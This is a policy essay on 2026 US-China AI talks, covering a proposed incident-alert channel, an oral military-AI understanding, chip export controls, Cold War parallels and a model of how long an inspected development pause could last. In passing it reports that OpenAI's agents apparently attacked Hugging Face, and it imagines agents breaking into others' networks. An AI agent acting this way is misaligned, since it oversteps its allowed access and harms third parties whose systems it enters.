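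On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the US kept chip controls out of these talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen the issue. Within a week, the two governments agreed at a summit in Washington to set up an incident channel.

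Their accounts of the year's talks differ in places:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on 20 September | A proposal to notify each other of serious incidents | "AI-related issues", with no mention of the proposal |
| Washington summit, late September | An incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | An incident channel and an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" |
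| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Closer coordination on safety, with AI always under human control |

The name matters less than what each government thinks the dialogue is for. Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry called it "integral" to a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He seems willing to make a deal with Xi but not to join a worldwide system.

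The understanding on military AI is the year's most specific result, but it is only oral. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi called for human control of AI in general (Global Times, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Under Bessent's wording, an army could probably comply by having an officer launch a swarm of drones that then selected targets without human input.

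Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers far more military decisions but is less binding.

The White House said in September that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a formal session or any such exchange since then. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

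Their next chance is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. China's ambassador to South Korea said Xi was highly likely to attend, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). Relations ahead of the summit have been tense. Sky News Arabia reports that US agencies warned companies they could lose their assets under new Chinese rules if they obeyed American export controls. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards.

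### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a procedure. Experts who spoke to VOA after the September summit described parts of one, which suggest roughly these steps:

1. A company discovers a serious incident, such as an AI agent breaking into someone else's network, and reports it to its own government.
2. A government office decides whether the incident passes a threshold that the two countries have agreed on.
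3. If it does, technical staff notify their counterparts abroad.
4. The other government warns the people who run the affected systems and asks for whatever else it needs to know.
5. If the incident affects nuclear command systems or something equally vital, both offices inform their leaders at once.

The experts suggest different triggers for a notice. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group would expect one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could give the other country time to prevent damage, but it would produce many more notices, each embarrassing to the sender. Chan's would produce few notices, some of them after the harm was done.

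Either threshold depends on domestic reporting, because a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. The companies may not know themselves. OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. The United States relies mainly on state laws to make developers report such incidents. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. China requires much faster reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, but its rules mainly concern harm to the reporting company's own systems, so they might not cover an attack by the company's agent on somebody else's systems.

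The two governments will presumably keep model weights and training methods to themselves. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Whether they would share details of a software flaw that an agent used is harder to predict. The affected country needs those details to repair its systems, but its intelligence service could use the same flaw to break into others. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

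Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks. A channel should work better for accidents, because a government whose agent has misbehaved wants its rival to believe it meant no harm. A government that attacked on purpose would say nothing or claim the attack was an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to agree in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

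A crisis line also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. American officials want a crisis line for when relations are bad, but Beijing may think it should offer one only when relations are good.

### Chips as leverage for a deal

Some supporters of the controls hope to see them lifted in exchange for an agreement. China wants chips, Washington wants limits on dangerous AI, and each could give the other what it wants. This would work only if China badly wants the controls lifted and Washington is willing to lift them.

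The 2026 talks provide little evidence of either. Washington would not discuss chip controls in September, and Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was already allowed to buy. Trump suggested the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But he does not seem to have asked for anything in return.

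Washington has used chips as leverage in trade disputes. In 2025, it allowed sales of the H20 chip as part of a deal that restored rare earth shipments. According to CNA, Trump also put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

This weakens the claim that the controls are a security matter. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, it is still dangerous after China buys more soybeans. A defender can reply that American missiles need rare-earth magnets, so trading a fairly weak chip for rare earths may have made the United States safer overall. That is a reasonable defence of the H20 deal, but it does not justify taking a share of the revenue or delaying a necessary restriction to keep a visit pleasant.

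Washington could avoid the problem by relaxing a control only in return for something that reduced the same danger. For instance, it might license chips for a large Chinese data centre if inspectors could check what the owner trained there. But China summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the possibility that the company's chips could reveal their location, so it would probably not welcome inspectors.

Leverage also depends on a believable promise. As Thomas Schelling pointed out, a threat gives the other side a reason to comply only if it expects that complying will spare it. Trump cannot offer China much certainty about chips. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says they want stricter export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A bill introduced in April would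 restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing could make a concession in December, and Congress could undo in the spring what Beijing got in return.

### Whether the controls poison the talks

Others think a government cannot restrict a rival's technology and still expect the rival's trust. Xi's behaviour in November is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. He hosted Trump three days after the remote-access rule appeared, and called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. He also said they should prevent escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve. China then extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

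In December 2024, the Biden administration widened its chip controls 16 days after the US and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China retaliated by restricting mineral exports but did not withdraw from the agreement. It had little to gain by withdrawing, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

China has broken off safety talks for other reasons. In August 2022 it cancelled several military talks and suspended talks on climate change because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. Beijing clearly links separate issues when it is angry enough, but so far disputes over Taiwan have angered it more than chip controls have.

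Controls may damage talks in less visible ways. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom it could talk to. She was blaming confusion about the controls more than the controls themselves.

The controls could also make Beijing suspicious of the talks. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Bessent gave them some grounds for suspicion when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the same officials restrict China's chips and propose limits on risky AI, Beijing may well see the limits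 as an extension of the chip controls. That suspicion could prevent any agreement that required China to hold back its own models, though it would not prevent an incident channel.

### What the Cold War kept apart

Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The idea that rivals can compete and still make agreements is at least as old as nuclear arms control, which Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies.

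Controls and agreements can coexist, as they did during the Cold War. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. During those years, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, limited their long-range missiles and abolished a class of shorter-range ones. In 1987, Americans were furious to learn that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The two governments still signed the treaty on shorter-range missiles later the same year, in December.

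Export controls and arms agreements did not always stay separate. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter tightened controls on technology exports and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II arms treaty. The treaty never took effect, though both countries mostly kept to its limits for several years.

Export controls and arms agreements are harder to keep separate for AI than they were in the Cold War. CoCom restricted machine tools and computers, while the treaties limited missiles, so Washington could sign a treaty without changing what it sold. An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to limit compute, which is also what the chip controls deny to China. American negotiators would be asking Beijing to accept a limit on something Washington was already preventing it from getting. The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up by the time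 of the first missile limits in 1972, whereas American officials want the chip controls to stop China from catching up.

An incident channel does not have this problem, because a country can report an accident no matter how many chips it has. The two governments can therefore probably negotiate small agreements about accidents and nuclear weapons without also negotiating over controls, but they probably cannot negotiate a pause that way.

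### Reassurance by costly signals

Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a state can show it wants only security by giving up something an aggressor would keep. This concession, known as a costly signal, also has to be small enough for a peaceful government to survive if the rival takes advantage of it. In 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops, which a leader who planned to invade western Europe would have wanted to keep.

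Suppose Beijing thinks it equally likely that Washington wants only security and that it wants to hold China down. Suppose also that a government of the first kind would make a certain concession 80 per cent of the time, and one of the second kind 20 per cent. If Beijing sees the concession, its confidence that Washington wants only security should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

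If both kinds of government are equally likely to take an action, such as giving a friendly speech, the figure stays at 0.5. Selling the H200 is a poor signal because a government that only wanted money would sell it too.

This suggests a few ways to make controls less provocative, such as keeping their scope narrow. If Washington restricted only the large clusters that can train frontier models, it would do Chinese industry far less harm than it could, and a government that wanted to cause that harm would be reluctant to limit its controls this way. The November rule's high threshold fits this approach, but its licences for five other countries do not.

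Washington could also publish the conditions for lifting a rule. It could turn Trump's remark about selling Blackwell chips later into a formula that takes a chip off the control list once the newest American chips are, say, four times as fast. This would bring back something like the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022. People who want the largest possible lead would strongly oppose it, which is partly why it might reassure Beijing.

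Advance notice is harder, because buyers use it to stockpile. Washington could tell the Chinese government about a rule a few days before publishing it, which would leave little time for large purchases. Washington would give up almost nothing by doing this, so the notice would not prove much about American intentions. It might still prevent an angry reaction to a rule that appeared just as the president was leaving for China.

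The two governments could also move safety talks from trade officials to a permanent technical office. Bessent negotiates about tariffs and farm purchases as well as AI, and he put the incident proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng at a meeting that was also about trade. With the tariff truce ending on 10 January, both men have a strong reason to make concessions on one subject in return for gains on another. The staff of a technical office would have less reason to do so, especially if both governments promised to keep it open during disputes. That promise would require China to give up a form of protest, since it has suspended talks to protest about Taiwan.

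China could send similar signals by publishing the criteria for its mineral licences, limiting its controls to goods with a clear military use, and ending its threats against companies that follow American export law.

Combining controls with agreements won't work if nobody expects a policy to last. Washington has already reversed itself on exports of the H20 chip to China, and opponents of chip sales will control Congress from January. The president gives up little by making a concession he might withdraw next month, so Beijing should not read much into it.

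### How long a verified pause could last

Pausing frontier development would require far more trust than an incident channel would. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Under it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, then pause development from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited centres.

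*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could last. Two countries, one six months behind the other, both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

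During the pause, however, both countries keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up faster, even though neither country's models have improved in the meantime.

How much inspection the pause needs depends on what cheating is worth. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before it pays for inspections, a race is worth 1, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in a race. With q as the chance of catching it, cheating is worth

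q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 = 3.2 − 2.2q.

This is no better than 2.5 if q is at least 0.32, so the inspectors can miss two cheats in three. But they have to find the cheating before the follower catches up. If they find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 0.32 when mw is about 0.383. As w shrinks, m has to rise, and each country pays 27 times m for the inspections.

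| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of cooperation after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Once the value in the last column falls below 1, each country would rather race than pay for the inspections. That happens after 18.9 months, much sooner than the five years in Plan A. The pause could last at least 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it could not start if they cost twice as much. If the countries also agreed to do the same safety research and checked that they did, the pause would last 25.5 months. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the pause would last only 10.9 months.

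Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates for illustration and says no evidence supports them. In the model, being overtaken during the pause is also decisive, although in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. The model leaves out the risk that inspectors learn secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider a main reason arms control is rare. The numbers matter much less to the general point that a pause that is safe when it begins becomes less safe as data centres grow. Neither government would see this change by comparing the two countries' AI models.

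In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and no pause would be possible at the same inspection cost. By keeping China short of compute, chip controls could therefore give the United States more time to respond to cheating. Slowing the spread of ideas might help more, since halving the rate adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

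But the follower also has to want the agreement. If both countries expect a race to leave the leader with 60 per cent of the control, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the pause can last only 2.9 months. Controls could shorten the pause in this way if they convinced Beijing that it would lose a race. They also encourage smuggling, which would make it even harder for inspectors to know how many chips China had.

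Gan assumes that compute will keep growing. If both countries stopped adding chips when they stopped improving their models, the catch-up time would not shrink. That would require the United States to accept a limit on its own data centres, but after returning from Shenzhen, Trump urged American communities to welcome more of them.
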